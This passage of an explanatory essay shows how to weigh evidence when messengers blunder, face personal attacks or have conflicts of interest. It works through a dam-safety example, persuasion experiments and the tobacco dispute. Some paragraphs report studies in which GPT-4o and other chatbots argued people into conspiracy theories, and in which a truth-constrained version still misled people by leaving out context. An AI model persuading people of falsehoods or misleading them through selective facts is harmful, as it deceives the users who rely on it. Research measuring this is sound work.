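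Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, compared this approach with an older theory of persuasion, which holds that people who think hard about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Madsen and Wong gave 260 people four stories in which a man advised a woman on a purchase or a bet, such as which headphones to buy. He offered either data or personal opinion, and the stories described him as either honest and expert or deceptive and inexpert. The participants estimated how likely she was to take his advice.

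Changing the argument from weak to strong raised the participants' estimates by 13 percentage points, while changing the speaker from unreliable to reliable raised them by 44. Both changes had an effect whether or not the story described the woman as knowledgeable and motivated to think carefully, which counts against the older theory. The participants could not look up the man's data, so even his strong arguments depended on trusting him, and they had good reason to ignore numbers from a deceptive adviser. The results therefore don't show that people care three times as much about speakers as about arguments.

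### Convincing arguments for false claims

Arguments can also persuade people who don't particularly trust the source. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Most of them discussed their theory with an AI chatbot that tried to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by an average of 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade without using facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

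Most other changes made no detectable difference. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds. But each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than half the standard effect, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

The researchers combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. Participants had rated on a seven-point scale how much they generally trusted new AI technologies such as ChatGPT. Each additional point of trust went with a further drop in belief of about 2.1 points. But even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than people who had talked with the chatbot about something else. The researchers measured trust rather than changing it, so the experiments cannot show how a scandal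 about the chatbot would have affected the results.

In this experiment, the content of the argument mattered much more than the listener's opinion of the source. That may not support Yudkowsky, because the participants could not check dozens of factual claims during a conversation, and other experiments suggest that false claims would have worked about as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a chatbot to argue either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

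Their first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model's arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by 12.1 points, and its arguments for them raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the arguments against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes in belief. In a later experiment, three newer models also raised belief in the theories, by 16 to 23 points. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points.

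The blogger Scott Alexander described what this is like for the listener in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other unorthodox authors, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

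Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. He applies this only to fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and elsewhere he mostly trusts his own reasoning. He also admits a drawback, which is that only people who follow strange arguments can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

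In reply to arguments of this kind, the blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing argument takes some work to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources will fail to make one. Being convinced by an argument should therefore be at least slight evidence that its claim is true.

The experiments with chatbots give some idea of how slightly being persuaded by an argument should raise confidence in its conclusion. The average changes in belief were about equal in both directions, as Alexander would expect, but large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for one. If we assume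 the conspiracy theories are false, a change that large has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the chatbot's conclusion. That would raise a belief from 50 percent to about 70 percent, but someone who had just moved 40 points would probably feel far more certain.

For a listener in Alexander's position, a blunder matters as much as if the messenger had given no argument. A resident who would find the spillway calculation just as convincing if it contained an error has only the agency's word to go on, and should discount that word as the previous section describes. The resident should be equally wary of a clever article arguing that the scandal proves the dam is safe.

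Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory that it had misled them, and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Learning of the deception would by itself justify only a return to their original level of belief, but the participants also heard new arguments against the theory, which were a good reason to go lower.

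### True statements chosen by an advocate

An argument whose premises are all true can still mislead by what it leaves out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The seller points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The law requires the seller's statements to be true but doesn't require the seller to reveal everything. The buyer therefore hears only the favorable signs, whereas someone who could examine the box would weigh all of them.

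The effect can be very large. Suppose that a soil sample from the dam has a 40 percent chance of being soft if the dam is weak and a 20 percent chance if it is sound. The agency accurately reports three soft samples. If it took no others, each sample has a likelihood ratio of 2, and together they favor a weak dam by 8 to 1. But if the agency took thirty samples and reported only the first three soft ones, it would almost certainly have found three to report in a sound dam as well, so the ratio is barely above 1. If the other 27 samples were all firm, the complete results would favor a sound dam by about 300 to 1.

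Costello, Pelrine and colleagues observed something similar when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories hardly changed, at 11.0 points, but its ability to talk people into them fell to 4.6 points, partly because it did not argue for the theory at all in about 15 percent of those conversations. It still increased belief in the theories, even though the fact-check rated only about 6 percent of its claims for them as false. The researchers think the chatbot was still misleading people by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

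A blunder matters here only if it reveals something about how the messenger treats unwelcome results. If the agency had hidden reassuring samples from another dam, the three soft samples would be much weaker evidence of danger, even though nobody would doubt that they were soft. The treasurer's theft reveals little about how the agency handles results. The agency could also settle the matter by letting outsiders see all its sample results.

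### Sorting the premises

These limits do not mean that a blunder discredits an entire argument. They suggest a way of working out which parts it affects:

1. Write the argument out as a list of premises, including the unstated one that nothing important is missing.
2. For each premise, note whether you or people independent of the messenger can check it, or whether it rests only on the messenger's data or say-so.
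3. Among the premises that rest only on the messenger, find those that the blunder gives you a reason to doubt, and discount those alone.
4. See how much of the conclusion the remaining premises still support.

Suppose that the dam is an earth embankment, which a flood could wash away by flowing over the top. The agency's report might then come down to five premises:

| Premise | What it rests on | Blunder that bears on it |
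|---|---|---|
| The spillway can carry 2,400 cubic meters of water a second | The owner's drawings and standard hydraulics | The jammed gate, since the drawings assume that the gates open |
| The largest flood on record brought 3,000 cubic meters a second | Old flood marks on the town bridge | None |
| A flood that large has a one in ten chance of coming within twenty years | The agency's forecasting model | The wrong forecast |
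| The soil in the dam is softer than its designers assumed | The agency's own samples | Invented measurements |
| The report leaves out nothing important | The agency's word | Suppressed results |

The embezzlement does not appear in the table. Even if it reflected lax supervision that extended to the engineers, it would be relevant only to the last three premises.

The wrong forecast casts doubt on the figure of one in ten, but not on the finding that the spillway is too small for a flood that has already happened once. Residents may be able to replace that figure with their own estimate. If the marks on the bridge go back 200 years and show one flood of that size, the chance in any year is roughly 1 in 200, which comes to just under 10 percent over twenty years. An estimate based on a single flood is weak, but it does not depend on the agency's model.

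Invented soil measurements would be more serious, but the resident can calculate how much to discount them. Checking the spillway calculation raised the resident's estimate that the dam is weak from 10 percent to 64 percent. Suppose honest sampling would find soft soil in 90 percent of weak dams and 10 percent of sound ones, while an unreliable agency would report soft soil half the time whether or not the dam was weak. If the resident is 80 percent sure the agency is reliable, and the soil results are independent of the spillway calculation, a report of soft soil raises the estimate to 89 percent. If a scandal lowers that trust to 40 percent, the estimate falls to 78 percent. If the measurements prove to be invented, the resident should ignore them and return to 64 percent. A neighbor who threw out the whole report would return to 10 percent, even though anyone with the drawings can check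 the spillway calculation.

The sum comes out this way because the soil and the spillway are separate reasons to think the dam is weak. In many other arguments, the conclusion depends on every premise. If the agency had said only that soft soil would let the dam slide during an earthquake, losing the soil samples would leave the resident with no argument.

The hardest premise to check is usually the last one in the table, because nobody can look up what a report has left out. But the dam's owner has the drawings, its own engineers and a strong interest in finding an omission. If the owner has studied the report for a year and has talked only about the treasurer, residents have some reason to think the report left out nothing that would have preserved confidence in the dam.

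## Attacks on the person: which are relevant, and how people respond

A dam owner who answers the agency's report by talking about the treasurer is making an ad hominem argument. Despite their bad reputation, some ad hominem arguments give listeners good reason to change their minds.

### From Locke to the textbooks

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke used "ad hominem" for a milder kind of argument, one that presses people with the consequences of their own principles or admissions. Suppose the owner had once demanded the closure of another dam because its spillway could not carry the largest flood on record. The agency could reply that by the same standard the owner should close this one. Locke thought such an argument could not establish the truth, because a person can show that an opponent is wrong without being right. The owner could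 escape the inconsistency by admitting that the earlier demand was a mistake.

Modern textbooks usually reserve the name "ad hominem" for attacks on a person's character, motives or conduct. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* notes that writers occasionally also apply it to the opposite argument, that a belief is probably true because the person who holds it is trustworthy. In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, the philosopher Scott Aikin (2025) uses this symmetry to work out when an attack is relevant. We take an expert's word because we think the expert is competent, sincere and fair, so evidence against any of these should make us rely on the expert less. Anyone who dismissed all attacks on speakers as irrelevant would have to dismiss all appeals to expertise too.

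### Kinds of attack

The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished several types of ad hominem argument. He thought they all attack an arguer's credibility to criticize the argument, and that this can be reasonable. The first five rows of the table give his types, and the last gives guilt by association, which is common in disputes about risk.

| Type | Example | When it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
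| Abusive | "The chief inspector is a drunk." | The inspector drank on the job, and listeners depend on the inspector's judgment |
| Circumstantial | "The director calls the dam unsafe but approved new houses below it." | The director already had the evidence and was free to refuse |
| Bias | "The agency's budget grows with every dam it condemns." | The agency would probably have condemned a sound dam too |
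| Tu quoque ("you too") | "The agency says we neglect our gates, but its own gate jammed." | The question is whether the agency should take over the gates |
| Poisoning the well | "They want the valley emptied, so ignore whatever they tell you." | Listeners have evidence that the agency's statements do not depend on the truth, and have only its word |
| Guilt by association | "A doomsday sect believes the warning too." | The sect supplied some of the data, or it believes false warnings more often than true ones |

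Writers draw the boundaries between these types differently, so the condition in the last column matters more than the label. For example, *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) gives a circumstantial example in which a man recommends a company after marrying the chief executive's daughter, but this example could just as well be classed as bias.

Poisoning the well is the hardest personal attack to justify because it comes before the source has said anything. If the agency denies wanting to empty the valley, the denial sounds like another lie. A listener who accepts the attack has already ruled out anything the agency might offer as evidence, even a spillway calculation that the listener could check.

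Guilt by association counts against a warning only if the group is more likely to believe false warnings than true ones. Suppose the sect believes 90 percent of the disaster warnings that prove true and 90 percent of those that prove false. Its support is then not evidence either way. If it believed only 10 percent of the true warnings and 20 percent of the false ones, the likelihood ratio would be one half. Its support would then halve the odds that the dam is weak, and a resident's estimate would drop from 47 percent to 31 percent. People who make this attack usually mention only that the sect has believed false warnings and leave out how often it believes true ones.

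Even a relevant attack rarely settles a dispute. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, the philosopher John Woods treats these attacks as ways to raise doubt about whether an opponent is arguing in good faith. He thinks a provisional conclusion of this kind is not a fallacy. The owner may reasonably ask whether the inspector was sober, but the agency can answer with a second inspector's report.

### Rules of discussion and degrees of belief

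Two theories explain what is wrong with a bad ad hominem argument. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed one of them, pragma-dialectics. They treat a fallacy as a breach of the rules for a critical discussion, in which people try to resolve a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One of these rules, the freedom rule, says that nobody may prevent anyone else from putting forward a view or questioning one. *The conventional validity of the pragma dialectical freedom rule* (2002) explains that a personal attack can break this rule by eliminating an opponent as a serious partner in the discussion.

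Whether an attack is a fallacy therefore depends on when it is made. Suppose an engineer from the agency tells a town meeting that the dam is unsafe, and the owner shouts that the agency is full of thieves. This breaks the rule, because the engineer has not yet had a chance to give reasons. If the engineer later says, "You should believe this because we are the dam agency", the owner may legitimately question whether the agency deserves that trust.

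Bayesians instead judge an attack by how much the fact about the speaker should change a listener's belief. Oaksford and Hahn use essentially the model of a doubtful source that Bovens and Hartmann proposed, in which an attack lowers the probability that the source is reliable. They illustrate the difference between the two theories with a politician who moralizes about the family. One critic objects that he was once seen arguing with his wife, and another that he cheats on her. Both attacks are of the same type and could come at the same point in a debate, so a rule about timing does not explain why the second is much more convincing.

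Their model also shows why the same doubt can matter much more for one claim than for another. Suppose a stranger recommends investing in a company, and a listener starts out 50 percent sure that this is a good idea. If the listener assumes that the stranger is almost certainly reliable, the recommendation raises the listener's confidence to more than 99 percent. Learning that the stranger is a sociopath, and so has only a 50 percent chance of being reliable, lowers it to 75 percent. Now suppose a patient is already 80 percent sure that giving up smoking is good for her, and her doctor agrees. An equal loss of trust in the doctor leaves her 92 percent sure, because most of her confidence did not come from the doctor.

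The two theories mostly answer different questions. A remark can be good evidence but unfair to make at a particular moment, and a court may exclude evidence of a witness's bad character for this reason. The freedom rule also protects the supply of arguments, which the Bayesian calculation takes for granted. Aikin points out that insults often work by making it unpleasant to continue the argument. They may also show onlookers, including the attacker's own allies, what will happen if they disagree. If the engineer stays away from the next meeting, the residents will never hear about the spillway.

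However, rules alone may not prevent the damage, because people still remember the remark about thieves after a chairman rules it out of order. According to *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites* (Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy, 2020), the philosopher Audrey Yap argues that an attack can reduce people's confidence in a speaker's claims even when they recognize it as unreasonable.

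### How people judge personal attacks

In work published in 2009, van Eemeren and his colleagues tested whether ordinary people recognize breaches of the freedom rule. Participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. According to Oaksford and Hahn's summary, they rated personal attacks that broke the rule as less reasonable than replies that didn't. Of these attacks, they rated abusive ones the least reasonable and tu quoque the most, with circumstantial ones in between. They were also stricter about scientific discussions than about domestic or political ones.

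People nevertheless often fail to object to abusive attacks in everyday conversation. The same research group studied why in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012). The researchers suspected that people miss such attacks when they resemble a legitimate challenge to someone's authority. In one of their dialogues, a museum curator says that a renovated building is safe, and a journalist replies that the curator may know about art but knows nothing about building safety. According to a review by Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (2014), participants rated such disguised attacks as neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

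The theories conflict over this example. Van Eemeren and colleagues count the journalist's reply as a fallacy because the curator never claimed to be an authority. But the curator gave little reason to believe the building was safe beyond saying so. A listener therefore needs to know whether a curator can judge if a building is safe, and the participants may have been right not to condemn the reply.

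Oaksford and Hahn tested whether personal attacks change beliefs, which ratings of reasonableness do not measure. They had 32 psychology students at Birkbeck College in London read 16 dialogues. In each, one person had formed an opinion after listening to somebody, and another replied with a personal attack on that source, such as "He doesn't know the first thing about cars." The students rated from 0 to 100 how convinced the first person should now be. In a second part, they rated how strongly that person had believed the opinion before the attack.

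On average, the attacks lowered belief in the source's claim from 50 to 37. Belief fell from 71 to 52 when the first person had strongly believed the claim, but only from 29 to 25 when that person had strongly disbelieved it. Attacks that broke the freedom rule had about the same effect as a legitimate reply, in which the critic answered a scientist who had vouched for her own integrity by pointing out that she had twice been caught tampering with results. The Bayesian model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the averages.

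That figure is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers adjusted four numbers in the model to fit eight averages. They also used only one attack of each type, and every attack had some bearing on the source's credibility. The experiment therefore can't show that people ignore irrelevant attacks, such as a remark about the source's haircut.

In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it, an extreme form of guilt by association. The argument's strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to do bad things than good ones. In two experiments, the researchers calculated how convincing the argument should be from probabilities the participants had given. In a third, they supplied the frequencies. The participants' ratings closely matched the predictions, even though the researchers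 had no numbers they could adjust to improve the fit.

Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, repeated the Dutch experiment but measured changes in belief. They found that people were highly sensitive to whether an attack was relevant as evidence, which the rule-based account could not explain. They doubt that jurors can suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to disregard a witness's bad character. But their participants were evaluating arguments, while a jury also has to deliberate and justify its verdict.

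People whose judgments fit Bayes' rule can still reach very different conclusions. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2018) compared Turkish and English participants, whose languages differ in how they mark whether a speaker witnessed something or only heard about it. The same Bayesian model fitted both groups well, but with different values for quantities such as the reliability of a source.

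### When messengers ignore their own warnings

Hypocrisy, the usual target of a tu quoque, may reveal what messengers believe, unlike theft or a wrong forecast. If the agency's director buys a house below the dam a month after the warning, residents will wonder whether the director takes it seriously. The purchase tells them less if someone who believed the warning would be likely to buy the house anyway.

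Suppose residents are 80 percent sure that the director believes the dam is weak. They think 5 percent of people in the director's position would buy the house if they believed the dam was weak, and 30 percent would if they did not. Someone without that belief is six times as likely to buy, so the purchase should lower the residents' confidence that the director holds it from 80 percent to 40 percent. The purchase is strong evidence because avoiding the house would have been easy and would have protected the director.

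Now suppose the agency asks everyone in the valley to contribute to a repair fund, and the director gives nothing. This looks just as bad but reveals much less about whether the director believes the dam is dangerous. One person's contribution hardly affects whether the repairs go ahead, so even people who are terrified of the dam have little selfish reason to pay. If 80 percent of believers and 95 percent of disbelievers would give nothing, residents who were 80 percent sure that the director was a believer should still be 77 percent sure. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each person gains by leaving it to the others. A climate researcher who flies to conferences is in a similar position, and AI companies give a similar defense when critics accuse them of building the technology they warn about.

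Weakness of will is another innocent explanation. Someone addicted to cigarettes may smoke while fully believing they are deadly. A doctor's smoking is therefore poor evidence that the doctor doubts the danger, and no evidence against the medical studies. But it may be a reason to doubt any claim by the doctor that quitting is easy.

Even clear evidence that a messenger doesn't believe the warning bears on the risk only to the extent that the messenger has relevant expertise. If the director were an accountant who had never understood the spillway calculation, the house purchase would be weak evidence about the dam. If the chief engineer bought the house, residents would have good reason to ask what the engineer knew that was not in the report.

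Experiments show that hypocrisy can make climate researchers less persuasive. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports online surveys in which people read about a researcher who recommended saving energy. They found the researcher less credible, and were less inclined to save energy themselves, if the researcher had a large carbon footprint. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), by the same psychologists, reports that a large footprint also reduced support for public policies that the communicator recommended. Communicators lost much less credibility if they had since reduced their footprints.

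Some of this reaction is reasonable. If a researcher cannot keep a house at a lower temperature, people have a reason to think that doing so is unpleasant. The loss of support for public policy is harder to defend, since one of the main arguments for a law or a tax is that it is difficult to get individuals to act voluntarily. But listeners may suspect that the researcher would escape the policy's burdens. Aikin thinks it is fair to scrutinize an argument more closely when the person making it would gain from a policy and would not suffer if it failed.

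People seem to dislike hypocrites more for being deceptive than for being inconsistent. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that when people condemn a behavior, they imply that they don't engage in it themselves. Their participants took condemnation as a better sign of good behavior than a direct claim to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their conduct. They did not judge hypocrites negatively if the hypocrites had admitted to doing what they condemned, but admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not help.

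If this explanation is right, people are angry mostly because the messenger gave a false impression of their own life. That is relevant to the warning only if people who mislead others about themselves also tend to mislead them about their evidence. A director who said, "I live below the dam because I can't afford to move", would give no false impression and would also remove most of the reason to suspect that the director doesn't believe the warning.

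### Reacting too strongly or too weakly

People whose judgments match the Bayesian model in artificial dialogues may still give some kinds of blunder the wrong weight. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds directly. Its first experiment had 439 college students, and its second had 199 American adults from an online panel. Participants read invented or obscure scientific claims, each credited to a named researcher. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half of the analyzed claims appeared alone, and the rest came with a criticism of the study, its author or both. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

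The table shows how many points less favorable the ratings were, on average, than ratings of the same claims without criticism.

| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a design flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data for an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
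| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The effects of the first four criticisms did not differ reliably in either experiment, and the last two criticisms had no statistically significant effect. Allegations of misconduct or a conflict of interest thus did about as much damage as criticism of the evidence. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more.

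An old fraud should reduce trust in a warning almost as much as fabricated data in the study at hand, so treating the two as equally serious is not a large error. If the dam agency had invented the measurements behind its warning, a resident's estimate of the risk should return to the prior of 10 percent. If it had invented measurements for another dam, and this cut its chance of being reliable to 20 percent, the estimate should fall to about 14 percent. An experiment like this one could easily miss a difference of about four percentage points.

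The reaction to conflicts of interest is harder to justify. If a researcher has consulted for a company, that is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence than an ethics committee's finding of fraud. To treat the two alike, people would have to assume that nearly all paid consultants report whatever suits their clients.

People probably react too weakly to incompetence, because a careless researcher can be wrong as often as a dishonest one. The experiment fits the earlier research on judging character, in which observers forgave poor performance more readily than dishonesty. But the criticisms in the experiment also differed in strength. In the foot powder example, National Science Foundation investigators had established the fraud, whereas colleagues only thought the researcher was sloppy. A finding that the researcher had mislabeled half of the samples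 might have had a much larger effect.

The researchers did not ask what participants thought before hearing that a scientist had made each claim, so it is also unclear whether any of the attacks left people more doubtful than they had been at the start. Without criticism, the claim that foot powder prevents cancer had an average rating of 3.03, where 1 was strongly in favor and 3.5 was neutral. A shift of 0.8 would move it to 3.83, on the unfavorable side. That would be an overreaction if people had started out neutral, but many probably doubted the claim from the start.

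Attacks may have less effect outside the laboratory, where people already have opinions and hear from many sources. In these experiments, misconduct and conflicts of interest had moderate effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy cite an analysis of negative political attacks that found an effect of only 0.04. The comparison is rough because voters usually expect rival candidates to attack each other.

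A personal attack can also make people think less of the attacker. In *Insinuated vs Asserted Ad Hominem*, De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald (2024) had 50 people read 39 dialogues in which one speaker disagreed with another. The participants rated the critic's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 10. Critics who gave a neutral argument averaged about 5.9 across the three qualities, while those who made an open personal attack averaged 3.0. Those who insinuated the attack averaged only 3.5. Part of the gap must exist because the neutral critics gave a reason that concerned the subject.

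This penalty could lead listeners into another mistake. If the owner keeps insulting the agency, residents may conclude that the owner has no better arguments and that the dam must be weak. Aikin says this inference is common on all sides of politics. It assumes that people with good arguments would use them. But if attacking motives works as well as criticizing the evidence, as Barnes and colleagues found, an owner with a good criticism might still prefer to talk about the treasurer. The owner's silence about the spillway is better evidence if someone has directly asked about it.

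Aikin also mentions an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some with hostile comments below it. Those who already had a view became more extreme after reading the comments. So residents who feel more certain about the dam after a bitter meeting should check whether they learned anything about the dam there.

The most common error may be applying different standards to different people. Aikin expects us to consider personal attacks relevant when they hurt our opponents and irrelevant when they hurt our friends, much as fans see more fouls by the other team. He would therefore avoid even relevant attacks when other evidence is available. Valley residents who have only the agency's word cannot always do this, but they can ask whether a theft by the owner's treasurer would have made them doubt the owner's engineer.

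## Conflicts of interest: the tobacco dispute

In the foot powder experiments, people who learned of a researcher's financial conflict of interest reacted about as strongly as people who learned of fraud. Whether a conflict of interest deserves that reaction depends on how much it determines what the speaker will say. The tobacco dispute lasted long enough to test this, and both sides did things that deserve criticism.

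### How a motive changes the value of a statement

Suppose the dam's owner would lose a fortune if the agency drained the reservoir. A resident thinks the owner would call a sound dam safe 99 percent of the time and a weak dam safe 90 percent of the time. If the owner announces that the dam is safe, the likelihood ratio for a weak dam is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91. A resident who was 10 percent sure that the dam was weak should now be about 9 percent sure. The announcement barely changes the resident's belief because the owner would probably have made it even if the dam were weak.

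If the owner instead admits that the dam is weak, the ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.01, or 10, and the resident's belief should rise from 10 percent to 53 percent. American federal courts reason similarly. They generally exclude reports of what somebody said outside court, but if the speaker is unavailable, they admit reports of statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

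It isn't always obvious which statements are against a speaker's interest. An owner who hoped the government would pay for a new dam might call even a sound dam weak 5 percent of the time. The ratio would then be only 2, and the resident's belief would rise to 18 percent.

If someone has an interest in making a claim, their statement should change our beliefs less (its likelihood ratio is closer to 1), but the interest is not evidence that the claim is false. The owner of a dam has just as much reason to call it safe when it is sound as when it is weak.

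### Doll and Hill

Deaths from lung cancer rose steeply in the early twentieth century. Many people attributed the rise to better diagnosis or to car exhaust, according to the review *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill hired a young doctor, Richard Doll, to investigate. Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that Hill had been impressed by how completely Doll had traced the men in an earlier survey.

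Doll and Hill at first suspected tarmac or car fumes of causing lung cancer, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*. In their 1950 study, they asked hospital patients with lung cancer and similar patients with other diseases the same questions about their habits. Of 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Doll and Hill had no financial interest in this result, and it was not the one they had expected.

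Nobody had to trust Doll and Hill, because other researchers could question patients too. Two German studies had already found that most lung cancer patients smoked, though few English-speaking scientists knew of them. Doll and Hill also recruited 40,701 British doctors, recorded how much they smoked and waited to see who fell ill. Researchers followed these doctors for 50 years (*Epidemiological science and cancer control*).

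By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers had 25 studies that compared patients with other people and 7 that followed smokers and nonsmokers over time. In the 7 follow-up studies combined, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as nonsmokers, according to the historical study *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The ratios in individual studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

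Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no increase in deaths among its workers. The advisers set them aside because the company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too sick to hold a job, and had no record of which workers smoked. These design flaws would have been just as serious in a study by a cancer charity.

### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and a founder of modern statistics, was the most eminent critic of the smoking research. He was also a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. In the late 1950s he argued that a common cause, probably genetic, might make some people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to develop lung cancer. Smoking would then be correlated with lung cancer without causing it. He cited data showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins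 did.

Fisher's fee was a good reason for newspaper readers to give his opinion less weight. But his objection was reasonable. Doll and Hill had not assigned anyone to smoke, so their studies alone could not rule out a hidden difference between smokers and nonsmokers. Anyone who rejected the objection because of the fee would have reached the right conclusion about smoking for a bad reason.

Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, and his colleagues gave a better answer in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *s* of smokers and a share *n* of nonsmokers have the trait, then:

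smokers' risk ÷ nonsmokers' risk = (1 + (k − 1)s) / (1 + (k − 1)n)

If the trait is more common among smokers, this ratio can never exceed s/n, however large k is. To explain a ratio of 10.8, the trait would have to be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 5 percent of nonsmokers had it, at least 54 percent of smokers would need to have it. If 10 percent of nonsmokers had it, no proportion of smokers would be enough. Nobody had found a trait for which the difference was close to this large.

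A second problem for Fisher was that lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that quickly. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits this evidence with defeating his hypothesis. A much more direct test came in 1996, long after the debate had ended, when researchers compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer among the smokers. Geneticists have since found variants associated with both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such common causes exist. But their effects are far too small to explain a tenfold difference, and *Causation, mediation and explanation* still holds that the trend over time effectively refuted his hypothesis.

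The British physicist P. R. J. Burch, who held to a genetic explanation into the 1970s, disputed the argument from timing. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that recorded deaths had risen at about the same time in men and women, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later. A year earlier, Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, a review of Burch's book of that name, had set out the conventional explanation that risk rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person began smoking. Someone who has smoked for 40 years would then have at least 16 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20, so death rates in any one year would depend heavily on when each generation started. Peto also accepted that better diagnosis had exaggerated the increase. Doctors would have become better at recognizing the disease in both sexes at once, which could explain at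 least part of the pattern Burch noticed.

### The cigarette companies

On January 4, 1954, the major American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research into the question. They also argued that lung cancer had many possible causes and that nobody had proved smoking was one of them.

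Readers could check the arguments against the published studies. They should have given the statement of belief a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the companies would have said the same thing whether cigarettes were safe or deadly. A later Scottish court case, *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, supports this estimate. In the case, which opened in October 2003, the British company Imperial Tobacco still refused to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence had been accumulating for half a century, and a competitor, British American Tobacco, had already publicly accepted that smoking causes serious disease.

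In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, concluded in an internal survey of the research that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A chemist has little to gain by telling his employer that its main product causes cancer, so his conclusion is much stronger evidence than the industry's public denials.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and secondhand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The ruling is a strong reason to ignore what the companies said about health, but their denials are not evidence that cigarettes are dangerous, because the companies would have denied the danger whether or not it was real. The evidence of danger comes from medical studies and, to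 a lesser extent, the companies' private documents.

### Who wrote the reviews

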